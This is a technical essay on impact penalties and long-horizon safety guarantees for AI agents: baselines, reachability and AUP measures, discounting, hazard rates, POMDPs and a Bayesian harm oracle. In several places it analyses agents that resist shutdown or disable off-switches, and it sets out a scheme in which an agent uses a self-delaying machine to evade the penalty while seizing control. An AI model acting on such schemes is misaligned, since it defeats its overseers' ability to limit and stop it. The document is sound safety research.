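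Even with rollouts, an agent may have no reason to prevent a delayed effect once it has been penalized for it, as Krakovna and colleagues found in 2020. Suppose an agent has to go to the shop and must open the front door to leave the house. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over and break a vase inside. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. It can't avoid the penalty, because the simulated agent does nothing after opening the door and so never closes it. Once the real agent is outside, it has already been penalized and the broken vase is the default outcome, so it has no reason to turn round and close the door.

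The repair agent is in the same position the day after the repair. It has already received the full penalty for the weak seal, so it gains nothing by reinforcing the seal. If the penalty also counts improvements as impact, reinforcing the seal would increase the agent's total penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the start of the task, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. But this is the inaction baseline, which also gives the agent an incentive to put the vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues try to separate good undoing, such as closing a door the agent opened on the way to its goal, from bad undoing, such as returning the vase to the belt, which reverses what the task was meant to achieve.

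One way to keep only the good kind is to use an inaction baseline and give the agent a reward in every state where the task is complete, so that undoing the task loses reward. Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this:

- A reward large enough to prevent undoing may also be large enough for the agent to ignore side effects that come with the finished state.
- Many tasks have no single finished state and pay out bit by bit.
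- An agent that keeps earning after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off.

Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal graph instead, a diagram of what causes what. The agent would leave everything downstream of the goal alone and could reverse the rest. At the plant, the water deliveries are downstream of a running pump and the weak seal isn't, so the graph would separate them correctly. Somebody would have to draw the graph, though, and Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a distinct goal state.

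### Three measures of deviation

A baseline is the state to compare the world with, but the designer also needs a number for how different the two states are. The leading measures all base this number on what the agent could do next from each state.

*Relative reachability*, from Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 paper, asks how many states the agent can still get to, and how quickly. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

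$$R(x; y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is a way of acting and $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps it takes to get from $x$ to $y$. This equals 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The penalty is the average loss over all states in the set $S$:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\left(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\right).$$

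Breaking a vase makes every state with that vase intact unreachable. Breaking a hundred vases removes far more states, so it costs more.

*Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, is the approach of Turner's 2018 proposal, and replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_n$, which can be random. $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most discounted reward the agent could expect under $R_i$ if it took action $a$ now and then did its best for $R_i$. Writing $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues' 2019 version gives the agent

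$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses in what the agent can achieve. If they penalized only losses, an agent facing shutdown could avoid it without penalty, because staying on only increases what it can achieve.

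The *future-task* approach in Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper builds on Krakovna's point about later uses of the same environment. After the current task, the agent imagines that it gets a new one, drawn at random, which is to reach some goal state $g_i$. It earns an auxiliary reward for being able to do so:

$$r_{aux}(s_T, s'_T) = \beta\, D(s_T) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_T),\, N_i(s'_T))}\right].$$

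$F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to reach $g_i$ from $s$. The factor $D$ is 1 if the current task is over and $1-\gamma$ otherwise. The maximum compares the agent with a hypothetical agent that did nothing during the current task. If that agent couldn't reach $g_i$ either, the real agent gets no reward for being able to reach it, so it has no reason to take the sushi from the customer. In a deterministic world, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

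### The discount factor as a soft window

None of these formulas sets a date after which effects stop counting, but each has a discount factor that gradually reduces the weight of later effects. With a discount factor of 0.9, an effect 100 steps away keeps $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, of its weight, so it is practically ignored. Raising the factor slightly, to 0.99, lets the same effect keep $0.99^{100}$, or about 0.37, of its weight.

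AUP applies the discount within $Q$. If an action destroys a reward that the agent could have collected 100 steps later, the attainable value falls by 0.37 of that reward at a discount of 0.99, or by 0.00003 of it at 0.9. Relative reachability can use two discounts. The rollout discount, $\gamma$, determines how much a loss counts if it begins late. The reachability discount, $\gamma_r$, determines how much a loss counts if the agent can still reach a state but needs more steps. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, an action that makes a route 100 steps longer reduces the reachability of its destination by 63%. At $\gamma_r = 1$, a longer route adds no penalty, and only a permanent loss of reachability counts.

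In the future-task approach, Krakovna and colleagues treat the discount $\gamma$ as the probability that the current task continues for another step. At 0.99, the next task arrives after 100 steps on average. If the operators can estimate how soon they will need the agent or the plant for something else, they have a basis for choosing $\gamma$.

The tank shows what a soft window does to a slow risk. Let each step be a day, and let the only value that counts be the probability that the tank is still clean. The rollout formula then charges the faster repair

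$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\left(0.999^k - 0.998^k\right).$$

| Discount per day | Weight after 100 days | Days until the weight halves | Charge for the faster repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 7 | 0.009 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 69 | 0.075 |
| 0.996 | 0.67 | 173 | 0.133 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 6,931 | 0.043 |

With a limit of 0.05, the repair is acceptable at 0.9, unacceptable at 0.99 and acceptable again at 0.9999. At 0.9999, the measurement mostly covers days when the tank is probably contaminated in both futures, as it does with the ten-year window.

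The factor $1-\gamma$ causes this by turning the sum into an average. Without it, the measure is a discounted number of clean days lost. That number rises from 0.09 at a discount of 0.9 to 7.5, 33 and 433 further down the table, and approaches 500 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A designer who wants a higher $\gamma$ to mean more caution should probably use the sum and set the limit in days. The same choice between sum and average comes up when a designer discounts the probability of breaking a limit.

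A soft window also has no cutoff after which effects go uncounted, so an agent can't escape the whole penalty through impact shunting. Instead, every extra day of delay reduces the penalty. With a daily discount factor of 0.99, delaying a permanent harm by 100 days cuts the penalty by 63%, and delaying it by a year cuts it by about 97%.

### The gridworld experiments

The experiments from 2018 to 2020 are small, and much of their value is in showing that the bad incentives described above appear in trained agents. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues trained an agent by trial and error for 10,000 episodes on each of several gridworlds, with 20 random seeds for every combination of baseline and deviation measure. They scaled the results so that 1 meant desired behaviour and 0 meant undesired behaviour.

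In the sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline scored 0, because the agent took the dish off the belt. With either inaction baseline, both scored close to 1. In the vase world, discounted relative reachability with the ordinary inaction baseline scored 0, because the agent put the vase back. All penalties with the stepwise baseline performed well there.

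Discounting caused some of the offsetting. With the inaction baseline and $\gamma_r = 1$, relative reachability did not make the agent put the vase back. Lifting the vase off the belt is reversible, so an undiscounted measure that counts only losses does not penalize it, and the agent has nothing to offset. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the extra steps needed to reach some states counted as impact, so the agent could avoid a penalty by putting the vase back.

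Krakovna and colleagues chose the penalty weight $\beta$ separately for each penalty and environment, using a measure of true performance that the agent couldn't see. A designer in a new setting has no such measure, so the scores show what a well-chosen weight can achieve but not how easy it is to find that weight.

Turner and colleagues' 2019 experiments test delay more directly. Their agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a pacing person or disabling its own off-switch. In two further worlds, it had to avoid putting a rescued vase back on the belt and avoid stopping a pallet on its way to a person. Episodes lasted at most 20 steps, and the agent used 30 random auxiliary reward functions. The table compares the versions of AUP that treat time differently.

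| Version of AUP | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stepwise, with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Stepwise, without rollouts | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Inaction, with rollouts | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

In the off-switch test of delayed effects, the episode ends unless the agent disables the switch within two steps. An agent that does nothing on the first step can still disable the switch on the second, so a one-step comparison shows almost no difference between disabling it now and waiting. For an auxiliary goal of staying on, Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their discount of 0.996. Rollouts restore the large penalty because they compare a simulated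 agent that stays on with one that shuts down.

The discount factor also affected performance in the version without rollouts. In the crate world, that version did best at about 0.996. Lower values made the agent reluctant to move at all, because its auxiliary values then depended mostly on adjacent squares and changed a lot with every step. A short soft window can therefore penalize harmless actions more heavily while missing distant harm. Performance also fell as the discount factor approached 1, because the auxiliary values took more experience to learn.

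At a discount of 0.996, an effect on the last of 20 steps keeps 92% of its weight, so these episodes were too short to show what happens when the discount gives a late harm almost no weight. They therefore don't justify recommending 0.996 as a window.

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues tested the future-task reward in five worlds. In the four small enough for exact calculation, the agent with a baseline caused no side effects and interfered with nothing. The exact method ran out of memory in the fifth, which had three boxes and three coins. Using a neural-network approximation there, the agent caused 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no auxiliary reward. They worked through the example of the door and the vase in the wind on paper but did not include it in these tests.

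Later work has mostly addressed other parts of the problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP and adjusts the penalty weight $\lambda$ while the agent runs, with guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This addresses the difficulty of picking a weight in advance. But a designer can't tell from a long-run rate which action caused a contamination that shows up a month later, and a method that learns from outcomes presumably has to wait for the late ones. The 2026 tests of language models on email and calendar tasks stopped each run after at most sixteen steps, which is too early to observe an effect that takes a month to arrive. For delays that long, the case for any of these measures still rests on arguments and toy worlds.

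### A hundred steps without a penalty

A penalty on single actions can also fail when the harm comes from a long plan. One objection to Turner's 2018 proposal concerns an agent that could seize control of its surroundings in 100 steps. Suppose control is so useful that an agent with any of the auxiliary goals would seize it first. The attainable value of every goal then already includes the benefit of control before the agent has it. Compared with idling, one step of the plan changes these values only by bringing control one step closer.

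Some made-up numbers show what this costs. Let each step in control be worth 1 to an auxiliary goal. If control is $k$ steps away after idling, it is $k-1$ steps away after acting, and the attainable value differs by

$$\frac{\gamma^{k-1} - \gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma} = \gamma^{k-1}.$$

At a discount of 0.99, the agent's penalty is 0.37 for the first step of the plan and 1 for the last, or about 63 in total. Permanent control is worth 100, so the total penalty is significant even though no single step's penalty is large. At a discount of 0.9, the penalty for the first step is only 0.00003, and almost all of the total comes from the last few dozen steps.

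In the objection, the agent avoids this penalty of 63 by first building a machine that watches it for 100 steps and then delays it by one step, unless it has idled at least once. The agent then gains control after 101 steps, whether it works straight through and is delayed by the machine or idles once and works the rest of the time. At every point in the plan, acting and idling lead to control at the same step, so the penalty is zero each time. Switching on the machine incurs a penalty of about 0.37, because it postpones control by a step. The agent doesn't have to delay any effects past the end of the measurement window.

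Turner answers such schemes with the same check he proposed against impact shunting. Building a machine to slow itself down doesn't help the agent's own goal, so the penalty of 1.01 rules it out. If the whole scheme is a single action, Turner relies instead on the comparison with an agent that cares only about the task. That agent would skip the machine and seize control directly, which the ordinary penalty covers.

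Rollouts would also defeat this machine. If both simulated agents idle for a while before the comparison, the machine never holds them up, because both have idled at least once, and the one-step difference reappears. A more sophisticated machine might still work despite rollouts.

The reply seems adequate for the device as described, but it means the impact penalty alone isn't enough. The extra check also rules out both pointless machines and some sensible precautions the operators would want. For example, reinforcing the seal doesn't make the pump run any better, so an agent under Turner's rule would get a penalty of 1.01 for doing it unless the designer made the state of the seal part of the task.

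### Which future to simulate

A rollout must also specify what the simulated agent does after its action. Having it do nothing is simple, but Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may be able to jump safely only if it also plans its landing. If the simulated agent jumps and then does nothing, it falls, and the real agent is penalized for an accident it would never have had. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next, for example by using its current policy. At the plant, this would help a careful agent that weakens the seal on Monday and reinforces it on Tuesday. However, the penalty would then depend on the agent's prediction of its behaviour. If it wrongly predicted that it would reinforce the seal, Monday's repair would look safer than it was.

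Doing nothing can also make the baseline branch too bad to be a useful comparison. Krakovna and colleagues note that an agent driving a car would not be penalized for spilling coffee in it, because doing nothing would lead to a crash.

In a 2022 post on the Alignment Forum, Schimpf and Fluri argue that none of these measures is ready for use outside gridworlds. In a rollout, the agent must predict the world many steps ahead, and its errors accumulate. They think this is worst for the future-task approach, because it simulates the baseline in parallel from the start of the task, while the stepwise methods restart from the previous step. The baseline that best handles the open door therefore depends on the longest chain of predictions. At the plant, an agent using this baseline in the second year would have to estimate what the staff would have done with the pump and the tank over all the months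 since the repair.

They have no experiments to support this, and not every rollout is "impossible to compute properly", since the doubled hazard rate at the plant is foreseeable. The objection is stronger when the agent doesn't know the hazard rate. If each simulated step had a 1% chance of sending the simulation permanently wrong, only 37% of simulations would still be right after 100 steps.

Schimpf and Fluri raise two other problems that no choice of discount solves. First, the measures generally assume that the agent observes the complete state of the world, though Schimpf and Fluri think AUP could work with less information, since it only needs to learn the value of its auxiliary goals. Second, all three measures need a period of learning before they work. If the agent learns in a simulator, what it learns may not hold at the real plant. If it learns at the plant, it has no reliable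 protection against side effects during its first repairs, and a seal it weakens then will still be weak after it has learned to avoid such damage.

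## Why a guarantee with no end date is hard when the state of the world is uncertain

The measures described so far let an agent ignore effects that arrive late enough, either because the window has closed or because the discount has shrunk them to almost nothing. To prevent this, a designer could drop the window and require the agent to respect its limit on every future date. At the water plant, the operators might ask for a 95% chance that the tank never becomes contaminated. Neither the faster repair nor the staff's slower one can meet that requirement, because the tank has a hazard rate of 0.001 per day even under the baseline, and the rate never falls.

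### Small risks add up

If the hazard rate $h$ is constant, the tank's chance of staying clean for $T$ days is $(1-h)^T$, which tends to zero as $T$ grows, however small $h$ is. Cutting the rate to one in a million per day only delays the decline, and the chance still falls to one half after about 1,900 years.

A permanent guarantee therefore needs a hazard rate that falls over time. If the rate at step $t$ is $h_t$, the chance that the failure never happens is

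$$P(\text{never}) = \prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-h_t).$$

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use the same product for an agent that has to get every step of a task right. The product is exact even when the steps depend on one another, because each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Multiplying the steps' overall success probabilities instead can give the wrong answer. In their example, two steps each succeed with probability 1/2, so this method gives 1/4 for both succeeding. The true probability is 1/2 if both steps need the same coin toss to land heads, and 0 if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

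The infinite product is above zero only if the hazard rates add up to a finite number. To see why, note that $1-x \le e^{-x}$, so the product is at most $e^{-\sum h_t}$, which is zero if the sum grows without limit. Conversely, the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the hazard rates. If the sum is finite, the part of it that comes after some late step is below 1/2, so a tank that is clean at that step has at least even odds of staying clean for ever. (This assumes that no single hazard rate equals 1.)

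A falling rate may still fall too slowly. With $h_t = 1/(t+1)$, the chance of getting through $T$ days is exactly $1/(T+1)$, which is 1 in 366 after a year and tends to zero. A rate proportional to $1/t^2$ does work, because the sum of $1/t^2$ over all $t$ is $\pi^2/6$. To keep the total at 0.05, set

$$h_t = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 t^2} \approx \frac{0.0304}{t^2},$$

which gives a chance of about 0.951 that the failure never happens.

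This schedule allows a 3% chance of contamination on day one. From day six, the hazard rate must be below the tank's baseline rate of 0.001. After a year it must be below one in four million, and after ten years below one in 400 million. So a permanent guarantee requires more certainty about later steps than about early ones, even though we can usually be less certain about dates further away.

Language-model agents may also judge their own later steps poorly. Lin and colleagues compared agents' stated confidence with their results on runs of up to 50 steps. That confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over whole runs hid overconfidence that appeared late.

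### The price of certainty

A designer who gives up on "for ever" can ask how long a guarantee lasts at a given level of certainty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, worked this out for AI agents doing tasks. The data came from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of task an agent can complete, where length means the time a skilled human needs. Ord suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the horizon $T_p$ at which it succeeds with probability $p$ satisfies

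$$\frac{T_p}{T_q} = \frac{\ln p}{\ln q}.$$

The 80% horizon is 0.322 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 0.0145 times as long. The same formula applies to the tank, which is assumed to have a constant hazard rate.

| Required chance that the tank is still clean | Share of the 50% horizon | Days, baseline | Days, faster repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 | 693 | 346 |
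| 80% | 0.322 | 223 | 111 |
| 90% | 0.152 | 105 | 53 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 10 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the required certainty is already close to 100%, adding another nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, makes the period a guarantee can cover about ten times shorter. Operators who want to be 99.9% certain that the tank is clean can have that certainty for one day if the staff do the repair, or for half a day if the agent does.

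Ord's model is about task success and doesn't cover side effects. In the model, one failed subtask ends the attempt, but an agent can damage something and still finish the job. Ord also measures human working time during the task, while the tank's risk accumulates over calendar days after the agent has left.

The model roughly describes task success. It predicts a ratio of 0.322 between the 80% and 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives later METR figures for the same AI model of about 55 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.36.

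Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a more flexible curve, $S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k}$, to METR's data. $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $s$ is a scale parameter. If $k$ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ cluster around 0.6 for AI agents, compared with 0.37 for humans. With $k = 0.6$, the 99% horizon shrinks from 1/70 of the 50% horizon to roughly 1/1,200. But METR's own curve fits slightly better, and Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon about twenty times as long as Hamilton's. The two curves differ most at very high reliability, where the data provide the least evidence.

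The finding that hazard rates fall may be an artefact of grouping together things with different rates. Suppose half of a large group of tanks have a hazard rate of 0.001 per day and half have 0.002. The group's average rate starts at 0.0015. The worse tanks drop out sooner, so the average among tanks still clean after 1,000 days is only about 0.0013, although no individual tank has become safer. Tasks can also differ in their hazard rates. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's can't rule out a hazard rate that rises within each task.

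Repeated runs of the same task carry more information. If each task has its own constant hazard rate, two runs of a 30-minute task involve a total of 60 minutes of risk. The chance that both succeed therefore equals the chance of one success on tasks twice as long, however much the tasks vary in difficulty. If the hazard rate rises within a task, the length that gives an equal chance is less than double. In Zhao's reanalysis of METR's first data release, that length was about 1.3 times the original for the median frontier model, and the intervals for all five frontier models pointed to a rising rate. The second release was less clear. When the analysis included only tasks that humans had timed, the intervals for all ten frontier models were compatible with a constant rate.

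Zhao's result depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, such as that difficulty per minute has the same spread for short and long tasks. It also comes from a single-author preprint in which AI assistants did much of the mathematics. Separately, *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites experiments in which earlier mistakes raised the later error rates of models that didn't reason before answering, while a reasoning model stayed fairly stable over 100 turns. It seems unsettled whether the hazard rate rises or falls during a task.

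The dispute matters less than it might seem for a permanent guarantee. With $k = 0.6$, the hazard rate falls like $t^{-0.4}$, which is slower than $1/t$, so its sum over time is still infinite and the chance of success still tends to zero.

### Forecasts that expire

The tank's hazard rate is known and simple. Often an agent has to predict a quantity that moves around, such as the level of a river, and its forecast gets worse with time. In a chaotic system, a small initial error $\delta_0$ grows to about $\delta_0 e^{\lambda T}$ after time $T$, where $\lambda$ is the *Lyapunov exponent*, the rate at which nearby starting points separate. If the agent can tolerate an error of $\varepsilon$, its forecast is usable until about

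$$T = \frac{\ln(\varepsilon/\delta_0)}{\lambda}.$$

Halving the initial error adds only $\ln 2/\lambda$ to this horizon. Suppose the plant draws its water from a river, the error in forecasting the river's level doubles every two days, and the agent can tolerate an error a hundred times the initial one. The forecast then lasts 13 days. Gauges that are twice as accurate extend it to 15 days, and gauges that are a thousand times as accurate extend it to 33 days. For the forecast to last a year, the initial error would have to be about $10^{55}$ times smaller than the tolerance, which no instrument could achieve.

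Not everything is chaotic. Wang (2026), in *Certified World Models*, works out how errors accumulate in a learned model of the world when each step adds a small new error $\zeta$:

- Where the dynamics pull nearby states together, old errors shrink while new ones arrive, and the total levels off. If half of the error disappears each day and up to 1 cm of new error arrives, the total never exceeds 2 cm.
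- In neutral directions, where errors neither grow nor shrink, they add up to at most $T\zeta$. At 1 cm a day, that is 3.65 metres in a year.
- Where nearby states separate, the error grows exponentially and the horizon is logarithmic, as for the river.

A model can forecast a quantity indefinitely if the quantity stays exactly constant and the model conserves it exactly. If the model gets the quantity slightly wrong at each step, the error can grow in proportion to time. Wang uses this to explain why astronomers can predict eclipses for millennia while weather forecasts fail after about two weeks.

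The certificates in Wang's paper are narrow. They apply fully to models that respect a known symmetry; for example, rotating the input rotates the prediction. They limit how much the prediction error can change when that symmetry transforms the situation, but the error itself may be large. The paper's experiments are also small.

Chaos is less of a problem for a limit on probabilities, as in the hurricane example. Decades of records may be enough to estimate how often the river floods, as long as the climate and the riverbed don't change.

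### Looking again

An agent can also renew its forecast by measuring again before the old one expires. Wang tested this on a simulated chaotic system with 40 variables, a standard simplified model of the atmosphere. The agent could make a fixed number of observations, which it timed using an estimate of how fast errors grow. When the estimate came from a model that respected the system's symmetry, the forecast exceeded its error limit 10% of the time in the median run. With an ordinary model's estimate, which overstated the growth rate about threefold, the figure was 63%. The same model produced the forecasts in both cases, but the overestimate made the agent observe too often and run out of observations early.

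The ordering held for all 20 random seeds, but on a second system it held for only two of three. Wang also proves that an estimate that is $c$ times too cautious needs $c$ times as many observations, so overcaution is not always safer when inspections are limited. If the repair agent had ten inspections of the seal for ten years and used them all in the first month, it would know very little about the seal in year nine.

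Renewal gives a weaker guarantee than the operators asked for. After each inspection, the agent may be able to offer 99% certainty for the coming week. If the weeks are independent, the chance that all 521 weeks in ten years go well is about 0.5%. Inspection also can't reverse contamination, so it helps most when it finds a weak seal early enough for someone to replace it. An agent that promises to keep inspecting must either keep running or hand the job to the staff.

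### When the agent can't see the state

So far, looking has meant seeing. Real observations are partial, and the standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has a set of hidden states, a set of actions and a set of observations. Each action moves the world to a new state with some probability and produces an observation that gives a clue about it. The agent keeps a *belief*, which is a probability for each state, and updates it by Bayes' rule. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief in state $q$ is

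$$b'(q) \propto \sum_{q'} b(q')\, P(o, q \mid q', a).$$

Suppose the repair agent doesn't know whether its repair weakened the seal and gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The daily hazard rate is 0.002 if the seal is weak and 0.001 if it is sound. The staff test the water every evening and always find it clean. After 30 days, the agent's probability for a weak seal is 0.49, and after a year it is still 0.41. Contamination is rare either way, so its absence is only weak evidence that the seal is sound. A direct inspection that is right 90% of the time would lower the probability from 0.5 to 0.1 in an afternoon if it found the seal sound.

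The agent can choose when to inspect, when to wait and when to act, and the best choice depends on its belief. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, proved that when there is no deadline, it is undecidable whether some plan for a POMDP reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. This means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every POMDP, goal and threshold, however much computing power it has.

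The core of the argument is about an agent that gets no information from its observations, so its plan is just a list of actions. One can build a POMDP that treats this list as a supposed record of a computer program running until it stops. The POMDP has too few states to check the record exactly, but random spot checks catch false records with high probability. A list with a high chance of success exists only if the program stops, and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide that for every program.

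Approximation doesn't help with goals of this kind. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) explains that no algorithm can reliably tell a best success probability above 2/3 from one below 1/3. Restricting agents to a finite memory doesn't help either, according to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013).

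The result is milder for an impact limit, however, because it asks the agent to avoid something. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) notes that the exact threshold question is undecidable for avoidance as well. But Fijalkow and colleagues report that in every POMDP, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of avoiding a set of states forever, to any precision. These results are compatible because the approximation fails to settle the threshold question only when the true value equals the threshold. If the operators require 0.95 and the algorithm finds that the best achievable probability lies between 0.93 and 0.94, they know the requirement can't be met. If the true value is exactly 0.95, every interval the algorithm computes will contain the threshold, so it never settles the question.

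So undecidability is a smaller obstacle to limits on side effects than the 2003 result first suggests. It still applies fully to the task if the agent has no deadline. The operators can avoid this by setting a deadline for the repair and leaving only the limit on side effects open-ended.

Several other restrictions make POMDPs easier to analyse. With a deadline, an algorithm can always compute the answer, though it may take far too long. With a discount factor, it can approximate the answer, because late steps contribute almost nothing. If all the uncertainty is about the starting state, and actions and observations are otherwise predictable, the agent can have only finitely many beliefs. An algorithm can also decide whether some strategy reaches a goal with probability exactly 1, though it can't do this for a probability of 0.9.

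Fijalkow and colleagues introduce a class of POMDPs called *posterior-deterministic*, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. Once an agent knows the state, it therefore knows every later state too. For this class, they give an algorithm that approximates the highest possible probability of reaching a goal, even without a deadline.

The tank belongs to this class if the seal's condition never changes after the repair, because the agent sees whether the water is clean and the hidden part stays fixed. If the seal can wear out unseen, which is more realistic, the tank no longer belongs, since a clean sample doesn't show whether a sound seal has weakened since yesterday. However, the undecidability theorem is about POMDPs in general. It rules out a general-purpose checker that could take any agent and any environment and certify the result,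 but a model of one tank with two or three hidden conditions is small enough to solve.

### When the model may be wrong

All of these calculations assume that the agent's model is right and only the state is unknown. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. It describes a system with a list of theories about the world, one of which is true, but which one is unknown. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm. The system assigns each theory a prior probability and updates it as data arrive.

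An average over the theories could be badly wrong if the true theory has a low weight. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory among those still plausible, and block an action if the chance of harm under that theory is above a threshold. As long as the true theory is in the plausible set, its estimate can't be higher than the most pessimistic one.

To show that it stays in the set, they look at $W_t = 1/P(\text{truth} \mid \text{data up to } t)$, the inverse of the probability that the system gives to the true theory. Data can mislead for a while, but $W_t$ never increases on average. They compare it with the price of a stock that no one can expect to profit from holding. Such a stock can't have more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting price, because an investor could then make an expected profit by buying it and selling at that price. So with probability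 at least $1-\eta$,

$$P(\text{truth} \mid \text{data up to } t) \ge \eta\, P(\text{truth}) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

This holds for all times together, without an end date and without assuming that the data stay similar over time.

The guarantee makes the system more cautious. Suppose the true theory had a prior of 0.1 and the designer wants $\eta = 0.05$. Its probability may then fall as low as 0.005, so the plausible set has to include theories with probabilities around that level. Suppose the cut-off is 0.004 and the operators accept a hazard rate of up to 0.003 per day. The agent gives 99% to a theory on which the repaired seal has a hazard rate of 0.002, and 1% to one on which it is 0.05. The average is about 0.0025, which is within the operators' limit. But the pessimistic theory is above the cut-off and its hazard rate exceeds the limit, so the system blocks the repair. It would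 take 19 clean days at another tank with the same repair to remove that theory from the set.

Bengio and colleagues saw this trade-off in a small experiment. An agent chose among ten slot machines for up to 25 rounds, and an explosion ended the episode if a reward was too high. With a low cut-off, the system rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were frequent with a high cut-off.

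The guarantee also covers only the risk estimate for each action. The system will never underestimate that risk, but the risks it accepts still add up. Bengio and colleagues note that a harm probability of 0.1 per step gives a 93% chance of harm over 25 steps, and in the experiment even a system that knew the true theory often failed with a threshold of 0.1. To protect the tank permanently, the designer would still have to lower the threshold over time, by something like the $1/t^2$ schedule.

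The main assumption is that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a draft forum note, argues that nobody can check this, because knowing that one of the theories describes the world well enough to predict harm would require the kind of confidence in the system's world model that the bound was supposed to provide. The note adds that if the assumption fails, the bound lapses entirely rather than weakening gradually.

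This seems right for the bound that holds at all times. Suppose every theory on the agent's list gives the seal a constant hazard rate, but the seal actually starts to corrode in the third year. Two years of clean samples would make the agent more confident, and even the most pessimistic theory on the list could be far too optimistic about year four. Bengio and colleagues have a partial answer: when observations are independent draws from a fixed source, the system's belief concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth. But a theory can predict ordinary observations very well and still be wrong about a rare harm.

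Records of harm raise a related problem. The theories "the tank is contaminated" and "the sensor reports contamination" make the same predictions as long as the sensor works, so data from a working sensor can't favour the first, which is the one the operators care about. A low enough cut-off keeps both in the plausible set. If tampering with the sensor also counts as harm under the first theory, the system can block tampering before it happens, which is a reason to be pessimistic.

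### Guarantees that can last

Some permanent guarantees do exist, but in a model with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, permanent safety is possible only if the system can reach a set of states from which harm is impossible. If harm were possible from every state, perhaps after several steps, there would be some number of steps within which harm had at least a fixed, nonzero chance of happening, wherever the system started. Avoiding harm forever would then mean avoiding it through infinitely many such stretches, which has probability zero.

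The simplest case is an *absorbing safe state*, a safe state that the system never leaves. If the staff drain and disconnect the tank 30 days after the agent's repair, the chance that it ever becomes contaminated is 0.058, because contamination can happen only during those 30 days. But losing the tank is itself a large side effect, and the state is absorbing only as long as nobody reconnects the pipes.

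A less drastic option is to keep the system in an *invariant set*, which it can move around in but can't leave. Suppose a controller halves any deviation in the tank's water level each day, while disturbances move the level by at most 10 cm a day. If the level is within 20 cm of its target today, it will be within $0.5 \times 20 + 10 = 20$ cm tomorrow, and therefore on every later day, so a tank that overflows at 50 cm above the target will never overflow. We can prove this from a limit on the size of the disturbances, without forecasting them.

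Without such a limit, the guarantee no longer holds. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the level will be more than 50 cm too high on about one day in 130,000, or roughly once every 370 years. That may be good enough for a water tank, but the probability that it overflows at some point is still 1.

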